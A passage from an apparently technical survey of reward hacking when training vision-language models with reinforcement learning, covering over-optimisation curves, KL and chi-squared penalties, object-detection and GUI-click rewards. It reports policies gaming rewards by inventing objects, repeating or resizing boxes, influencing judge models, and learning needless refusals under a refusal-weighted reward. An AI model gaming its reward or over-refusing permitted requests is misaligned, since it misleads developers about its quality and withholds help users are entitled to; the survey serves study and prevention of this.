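Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 for the true overlap of the sampled boxes and 0.05 for the annotation error. A box that scores 0.20 above average then has a true overlap that is, on average, 0.16 above average. If the error is as large as the real differences, as it may be for small objects, the gain in true overlap is only 0.10. Performance still rises with the score, but more slowly, so this mechanism alone can't make it fall.

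In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over a metric's ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Ordinary detectors that find more objects are usually better. The recall reward of Pinto and colleagues relies on this relationship and does not penalise boxes on empty background. A policy could only gain reward by putting a box on every doubtful patch, though it would soon be useless as a detector. Shen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded AP.

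In the causal variant, the metric is correlated with the goal but does not influence it. A model that has processed a photograph well tends to name the objects in it and answer correctly, so naming objects predicts good answers. But if a program rewards naming objects, the policy can add the names to its answer without using the image any better.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the (possibly invented) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A policy can be such an agent if it learns to influence its grader. One trained by Xiao and colleagues learned to influence the judge model that graded its image descriptions. A policy has much less scope to influence a program that computes IoU from four numbers than a model that reads free text.

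### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true performance changes as optimisation continues. Their text-only models are now of historical interest, but later work still builds on the curve they found. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

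The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to climb. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, performance peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gain reaches 1.36 at $d=2.7$ and falls back to zero at $d=7.4$. A run can therefore continue well past its peak before the model becomes worse than it was at the start.

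The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it also predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which the reward model's scores become less reliable as answers move away from those it learned from.

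A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the same curve on methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

The amount of preference data had a less tidy effect in the original experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for it. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward is at most

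$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller term sets the limit, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data.

In experiments with a 70B gold model, Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and the best gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase would raise it by about 40%. The exact form is less certain, because $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted sampled answers, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

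These laws apply most directly to judge models and other learned rewards. IoU is a fixed formula rather than a model trained on comparisons, and its faults come from inaccurate reference boxes and from whatever the formula leaves out. When IoU is the reward, performance may rise throughout training or start to fall early, and the formula alone is not enough to predict which.

### When a KL penalty helps

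The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a proxy is most reliable close to the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, and later theoretical work explains in more detail when the penalty helps.

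*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails (extreme values are very rare), and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy reaches ever higher quality as the penalty on KL divergence from the initial model weakens. If the error has heavy tails, some policies obtain enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the initial model.

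A policy can raise its average reward by producing rare answers that receive very large erroneous rewards. If one answer in a hundred earns an erroneous reward of 1,000, the average rises by 10, although the other 99 answers are unchanged. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such answers are common enough from the start that making them a little more frequent adds little KL divergence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors without any KL penalty. Normally distributed errors only weaken the link between measure and goal, whereas power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal make the two negatively correlated among the top scores.

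IoU never exceeds 1, so one answer in a hundred can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards avoid the catastrophic case. However, a policy can still exploit a bounded reward on most of its answers. The favourable result also requires independent errors, which are unlikely in perception. Small objects, for instance, are harder to locate and also have proportionally less accurate reference boxes.

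Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ under the initial policy $\pi_0$. For single answers, their guarantee is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward, each $\sigma$ a standard deviation under the initial policy, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) another measure of how far the policy has moved. Suppose the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. With $r=0.8$, the formula guarantees a true improvement as long as $\chi^2$ is below 2.8. With $r=0.95$, it does so up to about 10.

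The $\chi^2$ measure penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily than KL does. If training raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37 and $\chi^2$ is 0.64. If it raises the probability of a rare answer from 0.1% to 10%, the KL divergence is again 0.37, but $\chi^2$ is 9.8.

In the researchers' language-model experiment, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. The latter two results use the best weight for each penalty. Finding those weights required measuring the true reward, which a developer normally can't do so freely.

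### Safety and chart questions from 2B to 32B

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on VLMs. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. Most experiments used safety questions, which pair an image with a request that the model should answer if harmless and refuse if risky. The standard set had 649 questions for reinforcement learning and 320 for testing. A second version added ambiguous requests.

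The researchers compared three rewards. One, which they call outcome-only, checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". On a risky request, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On a harmless request, an answer earns 1.5 points and a refusal loses 1.5. This reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so it isn't an outcome reward in the usual sense.

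The answer-aware reward gives refusal less weight and adds as many as 3 points for using the words of a reference answer. The points grow with the square root of the share of words covered, so covering a quarter of the words earns half the points. The evidence-aware reward also adds points for mentioning items on a list of what the image shows, which averages about 19 entries. It deducts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. All three rewards subtract 0.01 per word.

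To measure real quality, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the oracle. It received the image, the request, its risk label and the reference answer. For each answer $y_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from the trained model, it decided whether the answer was a case of hacking, $h(y_{\mathrm{RL}})=1$, for example because it refused without need or ignored the question. In a separate step, it scored this answer and the SFT model's answer from 0 to 10, as $s_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. With $r$ as the training reward, the main measures are

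$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward hacking rate}&=\Pr[h(y_{\mathrm{RL}})=1],\\
\text{newly rewarded failure rate}&=\Pr[h(y_{\mathrm{RL}})=1\mid r(y_{\mathrm{RL}})>r(y_{\mathrm{SFT}})],\\
\text{reward-oracle gap}&=\text{mean of } s_{\mathrm{RL}}-s_{\mathrm{SFT}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Despite its name, the reward-oracle gap doesn't contain the reward. It is the average change in judged quality since SFT, and a negative value means that the model got worse. The hacking rates on the standard test set were as follows:

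| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but increasing model size did not eliminate hacking of the outcome-only reward. Under that reward, the 2B model's training reward rose while its judged quality fell to 0.98 points below the SFT model's. At 32B, quality was still 0.64 points lower, and the oracle scored 54.9% of answers below the SFT model's answers to the same questions. Under the answer-aware reward, average quality improved at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before.

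Ambiguous requests made hacking more common. In the 2B model, the hacking rate rose to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing such a request and 0.5 for answering it. It rose to 30.6% under the answer-aware reward, which slightly favours answering.

Yao and colleagues trained the 2B model on chart questions with a reward for format alone. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold, while judged quality declined. Because a reward that starts near zero can easily multiply, the accuracy gained per point of reward is more informative than these multiples. It was 0.17 points with the format reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 with answer-aware rewards. The format reward was a weak proxy, but this wasn't a collapse, since accuracy still rose.

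The evidence-aware reward is an example of the causal variant, since the policy can earn reward by naming objects without using the image. Hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than under the answer-aware reward. No single comparison is strong evidence, because 2.2 points is only about seven answers out of 320, but hacking was higher at all four sizes. The penalty for unlisted words may also have contributed, because it lowers the reward for correct descriptions that use other words.

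On the chart questions, a judge model rather than a keyword program checked the visual evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the training judge and the oracle, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. Training on the safety questions with a judge model other than Qwen3-VL-235B would be a cleaner test.

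A separate experiment compared three algorithms under an easily exploited reward. One exact refusal sentence scored 5 points and most other responses scored −1, whether or not the request was risky. With GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% for models from 2B to 8B. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, it was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a relative of GRPO with different clipping, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

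Part of the difference may come from how the algorithms scale rewards. If one answer in a group of eight contains the magic sentence and the others earn −1, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.6 because it divides by the standard deviation, while RLOO in its basic form gives it 6. A policy that refuses everything earns the highest reward, and at 2B GRPO was the slowest of the three to raise the reward. The ranking may therefore reflect how quickly each algorithm learns to refuse everything, and longer training could shrink the difference between them.

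### Whether training created the failures

In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that reinforcement learning creates failures, but the measure can't establish this because it doesn't account for whether the SFT model's answer was sound.

Suppose the SFT model gives long, irrelevant answers to 30 of 100 harmless questions. Training turns these into short, needless refusals and leaves the other 70 answers unchanged, so the model still fails on the same questions as before. If the refusals score higher, perhaps because they are shorter or use more of the right words, the hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 100%.

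What the measure does show follows from its definition:

$$\frac{\text{newly rewarded failure rate}}{\text{reward hacking rate}}=\frac{\Pr[\text{reward rose}\mid\text{hacking}]}{\Pr[\text{reward rose}]}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the reward rose more often on hacking answers than on answers in general, which is a useful warning about the reward function. To count the failures that RL training created, researchers would need the oracle to label the SFT answers too. They could then count the questions where a sound answer became a bad one and subtract those where a bad answer became sound.

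The quality scores are better evidence because they compare the two models on each question, but they also have weaknesses. The oracle's prompt identified which answer came from the trained model, and any difference in score, however small, counted as worse. Two samples from an unchanged model would also differ, so some answers would count as worse even if training had done no damage.

Comparing rewards removes much of this problem. At 32B, with the same oracle and prompt, 54.9% of answers were worse under the outcome-only reward and 26.4% under the answer-aware one. The 28.5-point difference is hard to attribute to noise or to a general bias against trained models. It may still overstate the advantage of the answer-aware reward, because that reward gives credit for using words from the reference answers, and the oracle was given the same answers. The policy, the oracle and the model that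 wrote the references are also all from the Qwen family, and people did not check the labels on a large scale.

The definition of hacking also limits the result. The criteria in the oracle's prompt all describe unhelpful answers, mostly needless refusals, so a policy that began helping with dangerous requests could have a low hacking rate, although its quality scores would suffer.

The outcome-only reward was also deliberately weighted towards refusal. If the policy assigns probability $p$ to a request being risky, refusing has an expected reward of $4.5p-1.5$ and answering $1.5-4.5p$, so refusing has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds one third. With the length penalty, and assuming a ten-word refusal and a hundred-word answer, the threshold falls to 23%. In the standard training set, 234 of the 649 requests (36%) were risky, so a policy that ignored the image and the request would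 earn more reward by always refusing than by always answering.

The experiment therefore shows that VLMs learn to over-refuse when the reward favours it, and that greater size doesn't fully protect them. It doesn't show how often the rewards developers use have this bias. The results under the answer-aware reward are more relevant to that question. Average quality rose under that reward, but a substantial minority of answers got worse.

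### Penalties, early stopping and measures kept out of training

These experiments used a KL penalty with the common weight of 0.04, and hacking still reached 48.1%. If the initial model refuses an ambiguous request half the time and training raises this to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37, which the weight reduces to a penalty of 0.015. Under the outcome-only reward, the same change raises the average reward by 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 points. GRPO rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the penalty is clearly far too weak to matter here. It works best against outputs that the initial model almost never produces, such as nonsense text, and does little against bad behaviours the model already shows, such as refusing or repeating boxes.

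Early stopping helps when true performance rises before it falls and someone can tell where the peak is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average. If performance falls from the start, as judged quality did for the 2B model under the outcome-only reward, early stopping can't improve on the model as it was before training.

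To find the point where performance peaks, developers need an oracle, a more trusted measure kept out of training. An oracle can help them detect a general decline that doesn't show in the training reward, but only in the abilities the oracle measures. The average score can also rise while a quarter of the answers get worse, so developers need to check separate kinds of questions and failures too.

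*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) reports a particularly clear case with robot policies, which are not VLMs. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9, a problem that the success rate alone would not reveal. When the reward was the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

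The explanation comes from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$,

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Under mild optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average across all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common. Optimising more gently slowed this change but did not prevent it.

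This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They sample outputs from the initial policy, sort them into successes and types of failure, and score them with the proposed reward. If a type of failure scores higher than competing behaviours, training will probably make it more common. This prediction held in all nine of the main robot studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. The same reasoning would have revealed the problem with Yao and colleagues' outcome-only reward, which is higher for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. The check misses failures that the initial policy never produces or that nobody thought to label.

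## How rewards for locating objects are gamed

In VLM-R1's detection experiment, Shen and colleagues trained a model to maximise mAP, but its mAP fell. The scoring rule caused this. It works well in ordinary testing, but when used as a reward it lets the model predict nonexistent objects without penalty.

### Why training on mAP lowered mAP

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for open-vocabulary detection, in which the prompt names the objects to look for and the model writes a labelled box for each one it finds. The labels in their dataset are full descriptions rather than single words. They added one to three descriptions from other images to each prompt, so the model also had to recognise when a described object was absent. The reward was the mAP of each answer, computed with the standard COCO code, plus a point for correct formatting.

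That code, by Dollar and Lin (2015), records a precision of −1 for any category without reference objects and leaves that category out of the average. A rule like this is necessary because recall is undefined when there are no reference objects.

Suppose a photograph shows one dog, and the prompt asks for dogs, cats, horses, bicycles and umbrellas. An answer with only a perfect box around the dog gets an mAP of 1, because its AP for dogs is 1 and the four absent categories are left out of the average. Adding boxes for an imaginary cat, horse, bicycle and umbrella leaves the mAP at 1, because those categories are still left out.

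Uncertainty teaches the policy to invent objects, which a tie alone would not do. Suppose a dark shape in the background has a 5% chance of being a cat. If it is a cat, leaving it out lowers the mAP to 0.5, while a good box keeps it at 1. If it is not a cat, the box doesn't lower the mAP. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward at any probability above zero. Under the rewards of Pinto et al. and Chaybouti et al. that penalise every false positive, guessing does so only when the probability is above about one in four.

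Repeating boxes also barely lowers the reward. Every box had a confidence of 1, and the code ranks tied boxes in the order they appear. Wrong boxes at the end of an answer therefore rank last and do not lower AP. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the policy repeats both right and wrong boxes and still gets a fairly high reward.

The rule does little harm in an ordinary test because the code pools all the images, and nearly every category appears in some of them. Suppose a test set has ten images, only the fifth shows a cat, and the model reports a cat in all ten. If a program computes the reward image by image, the model gets full marks for cats on the fifth image and loses nothing on the other nine. When the program pools the images, the four false cats in earlier images rank ahead of the real one. Precision at the real cat is therefore 1/5, and the AP for cats is 0.2.

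The training reward and the test score thus used the same formula but measured different things. The test prompts also named all 80 COCO categories for every image, so the model had many more chances than in training to report objects that weren't there.

Shen and colleagues tested on COCO, excluding categories with more than ten boxes, and on OVDEval. OVDEval includes deliberately misleading labels and uses a version of average precision (AP) that is harder to inflate with extra boxes. The precision and recall figures are for the filtered COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

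| Training | mAP, filtered COCO | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.50 |
| Reward: AP at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| Reward: mAP with penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |

Training with mAP as the reward lowered precision by ten points without improving recall, so the extra boxes did not find more objects. The 2.4-point fall in mAP is less likely to be chance because mAP fell by a similar amount in the run rewarded with AP at one threshold, and both runs also did worse on OVDEval.

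### What the length penalty changed

The successful reward multiplies mAP by a factor that compares the number of reference boxes, $L_{\mathrm{gt}}$, with the number the model wrote, $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$:

$$R=\min\!\left(1,\frac{L_{\mathrm{gt}}}{L_{\mathrm{pred}}}\right)\cdot \mathrm{mAP}.$$

The answer with one dog and four imaginary objects now scores 0.2 instead of 1. For the dark shape, boxing both the dog and the cat scores 1 if the cat is real and 0.5 if it is not. Boxing only the dog scores 0.5 if the cat is real and 1 if it is not. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

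The problem was visible during training, when answers grew much longer with AP as the reward. A KL penalty slowed this growth but did not stop it. With the length factor, answers stayed short even though the detection runs set the KL weight to zero. Correcting the reward therefore limited length more effectively than keeping the policy close to its starting point.

Shen and colleagues also observed the policy begin to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes, which they call an "aha moment". But the prompt already asked for written reasoning, and the new reward encouraged the policy to decide how many boxes to write, so the change may not mean that the model detected more objects. Results from the larger models support this reading. At 32B, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0, but recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7.

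Not all of the improvement on OVDEval was specific to reinforcement learning. It raised average precision for recognising celebrities from 13.2 to 55.0, but supervised fine-tuning reached 50.4. For objects described by their position, average precision fell from 47.9 to 42.9 with reinforcement learning.

The training data also mattered. When the researchers trained the model on COCO, which has one-word labels, mAP ended at 12.6, again below the untrained model's. They suggest that richer descriptions force the model to reason, though they did not test this separately.

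### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

A model that operates a computer or phone receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", and must find the element to click. Researchers call this task graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. The usual benchmarks, including ScreenSpot and its corrected version ScreenSpot-v2, count a click as correct if it falls inside the target element's annotated box. Some models output the click as a point, while others output a box whose centre becomes the click.

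In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained box-writing models with two common rewards. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the reference box and 0 otherwise, while the IoU reward increases with the overlap between the boxes. With the hit reward, click accuracy rose, but the boxes shrank and IoU fell later in training. With the IoU reward, the boxes grew and overlap improved, but click accuracy fell.

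Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and spans 200 to 300 horizontally. One sampled answer is a 40 by 20 pixel box in the middle of the button. Its centre is on the button, so the hit reward is 1, but its IoU is only 800/4,000, or 0.2. Another answer has the same height and left edge as the button but extends to 420, over the neighbouring label. Its IoU is higher, at 4,000/8,800, or 0.45, but its centre is at 310, outside the button, so the hit reward is 0. If these are the only two answers in a group, the hit reward raises the probability of the small box, while an IoU reward raises that of the large one.

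The hit reward indirectly favours smaller boxes. A box that lies wholly inside the button always earns the reward because its centre is inside too, while a box that sticks out on one side may not.

A perfect box gets the highest IoU, but when the policy is unsure of an object's position, an oversized box can score higher than one of the correct size. Suppose a button might start at 180 or at 220. A box of the correct width, from 200 to 300, has an IoU of 0.67 in either case. A box from 180 to 320 covers both possible positions and has an IoU of 0.71 in either case.

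Zhou and colleagues call both outcomes reward hacking. For a system that only needs to click, the term fits the IoU reward better, because clicks became less accurate under that reward. The shrinking boxes matter only if something else uses them.

Adding the two rewards together did not reliably solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate training. The researchers therefore included a term for the position of the edges, with the total

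$$R = R_{\mathrm{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\mathrm{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\mathrm{box}}.$$

The new term is the harmonic mean of four scores, one for each edge of the box. Each score is 1 minus the edge's error, measured as a fraction of the screen's width or height. According to the paper's training curves, the term improved accuracy and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the right size.

The term failed when used on its own, and the model did not even learn to format its answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the term rewards poor boxes too highly. The button example supports this, since the box that extends to 420 still earns 0.975 on a 1,280 by 720 pixel screen. The finished model reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot, but the researchers had also changed how GRPO weights long answers and difficult examples, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

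Some later systems avoid the conflict by having the model output a click point as well as a box, so that the size of the box no longer affects where the click lands. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) rewards the point for landing inside the target and the box for its IoU. *GUI-C²* (2026) does much the same, and uses the box only to help decide whether to refine the prediction.

### All-or-nothing clicks and credit for near misses

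Two papers compared several click rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) varied both the reward and whether the model output a box or a point. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) always had the model output a box. Their accuracies come from different benchmarks, so only accuracies in the same column can be compared.

| Reward | GuirlVG, ScreenSpot | GUI-G², ScreenSpot-v2 |
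|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.6% | 88.8% |
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| IoU | 81.6% | – |
| 1 if within 80 pixels of the centre | 82.7% | – |
| 1 if the click is inside the box | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Click inside the box and IoU above 0.5 | – | 86.5% |
| Gaussian | – | 93.3% |

In both projects, rewarding the click itself worked better than rewarding an IoU above 0.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that the reward should match the task's purpose, but their comparison also changes the output from a box to a point.

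The Gaussian reward of Tang and colleagues gives credit for near misses. If the predicted centre is $d_x$ and $d_y$ pixels from the centre of an element of width $w$ and height $h$, one part of the reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{point}}=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma_x=\tfrac{w}{2},\quad \sigma_y=\tfrac{h}{2}.$$

The other part, coverage, turns both boxes into bell-shaped distributions of this kind and measures how much they overlap. For the button, the small central box earns 1.00 for position and 0.74 for coverage, while the large one earns 0.49 and 0.82. A perfect box earns 1 for each. The reward therefore favours the accurate click but still depends on the box's size.

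Scaling the reward's spread to each element was essential. With the same spread for every element, accuracy was only 87.8%, about the same as with the simple click reward. Accuracy was 88.4% when the Gaussian applied only inside the target box, so near misses earned nothing. Credit for near misses helps most when every sampled click misses, because an all-or-nothing reward would give the whole group 0.

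Other developers would probably see a smaller advantage over the click reward than 5.9 points. The models trained with all-or-nothing rewards scored below the 88.8% that Tang and colleagues list for the untrained model, which suggests these baseline runs went badly. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on another family of models for operating apps, found that graded rewards performed about as well as a simple click reward, and the developers kept the simple one.

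GuirlVG reports that the untrained model scored 72.6% on ScreenSpot, but GUI-G² lists it at 84.7%, so the starting point is uncertain and a large part of GuirlVG's gain may come from how it prompted the model. GuirlVG also required written reasoning, whereas GUI-G² did without it after finding that it lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 88.7%.

Kang and colleagues also tried to limit over-optimisation by changing the KL penalty. They multiplied it by each answer's reward as a share of the maximum, so that the highest-scoring answers were held most closely to the initial model. With a weight of 0.0001, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.4%. But accuracy was 84.7% with no penalty and 77.5% with the modified penalty at a weight of 0.000001. A penalty that small is close to none, so it can hardly explain the seven-point difference. Variation between runs is a more likely cause, and could also account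 for some of the smaller differences in the table.

### Rewarding what a click does

*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) measured both this variation and a fault in the click reward. Web pages often offer several ways to do the same thing. For example, a shop links to a product from both its picture and its title, but the annotation marks only one, so a click on the other gets a reward of 0 even though it would have worked.

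The researchers wrote a program that carries out clicks on live web pages and records what happens. They counted a click as correct if it had the same outcome as clicking the annotated target. They had three strong models with 7 or 8 billion parameters locate elements on a code-hosting site and an online shop. Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, about one in five on the code-hosting site and one in three on the shop were correct by this definition.

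They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with two rewards. The box reward accepted only clicks in the annotated box, while the outcome reward also accepted clicks on any other element that did the same thing. Of the 1,589 training examples, 313 had such an alternative. Each figure below averages three runs that differed only in random seed.

| Test | Untrained | Box reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
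| Code-hosting site, new page layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Online shop, not used in training | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Mind2Web (real web pages) | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

The more accurate reward made no consistent difference across training runs. On ScreenSpot-v2, training with the outcome reward gave a score 1.42 points higher with one seed, 0.24 lower with another and 1.42 lower with the third. Both 1.42-point differences passed a standard significance test, so a single run could have suggested a real effect in either direction. The test accounts for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs.

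Models trained with the box reward did not learn to avoid the unannotated alternatives. On 96 held-out examples where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, every trained model always achieved the intended outcome but clicked the annotated element only 27% to 29% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward's errors on these examples as label noise that averages out.

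However, the test had little room to show a benefit, because the untrained model already achieved the right outcome on 92% of those examples and training lasted only 396 updates. The extra credit might help more with a larger model or a task with many steps.

In evaluation, the same errors do not average out when the test is repeated. The box rule undercounts every model's correct clicks, by an estimated 0.2 to 1.8 points on ScreenSpot-v2. Correcting the undercount reduces the lead of one specialised clicking model, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, over another, GTA1-7B, from 2.9 points to 1.7. Across 58 published comparisons, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was only 1.15 points, and none of the 29 papers that Yuan and colleagues examined reported variation between runs on this benchmark.

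### When reward errors cancel out

The difference between VLM-R1 and this experiment follows from how a policy learns. Write the reward as true quality plus an error, and let $\bar e(x,y)$ be the average error for answer $y$ to input $x$, given everything the policy can see. The error then contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\bar e(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

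to the expected gradient of the average reward. If $\bar e$ is the same for every answer, this term is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 1. Such errors make individual updates less reliable but don't push the policy in any direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the result approximate.

If the average error in the reward differs between answers, it can bias what the policy learns, and the harm depends on whether the error gives a worse answer as much reward as a better one. Suppose a page has three links to the same profile, and the policy can't predict which one the annotator marked as correct. A click on any of the three gets an average reward of 1/3, and a click elsewhere gets 0. Good clicks get too little reward but still more than bad ones, so the error mainly slows learning. Even if annotators always marked the top link, the policy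 would just learn to prefer one working link over the other two.

In VLM-R1, the error in the reward favoured worse answers. Reporting a cat that wasn't in the image lowered the quality of the answer but not the reward, and the policy could invent objects on every prompt. The IoU reward for clicking had a similar fault. When the target's position was uncertain, a box that was too large had a higher expected reward than one of the right size, and the policy could exploit this because it controls the size of its boxes.

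Errors from careless annotation matter more when they are consistent than when they are random. If reference boxes are sometimes a few pixels too wide and sometimes too narrow, the errors largely cancel over many images, but if annotators always include an object's shadow, the policy can learn to include it too. Random errors also need enough different examples to cancel. When a run repeats a handful of images many times, an accidental error in one box recurs on every pass, and the policy may learn it.

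Developers can look for exploitable errors in a reward before training by deliberately spoiling correct answers. They can add boxes for absent objects, repeat a box, or double its size, and then recompute the reward. If it stays the same or rises, the policy can exploit the reward without locating objects any better. In VLM-R1, adding one box for an absent cat to a correct answer would have revealed the fault.

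## Caption and medical-report metrics as rewards

A program can compare two boxes with simple arithmetic, but to score a VLM's description of an image, it has to compare two texts. Researchers have used text metrics as rewards since 2015, first for captions of everyday photographs and later for reports on chest X-rays. A metric that agrees well with human judgement in ordinary testing can still be a poor reward, and the clearest early example is the caption metric SPICE.

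### CIDEr and SPICE

Each photograph in COCO comes with at least five captions written by people. CIDEr measures how much wording a new caption shares with them. For sequences of $n$ words, it is the average cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c,S)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(s_j)\rVert},$$

where $c$ is the new caption, $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the human ones, and $g_n$ lists how often each sequence occurs, weighted by its rarity. The full score averages over sequences of one to four words. Published figures rescale it, so they can exceed 100.

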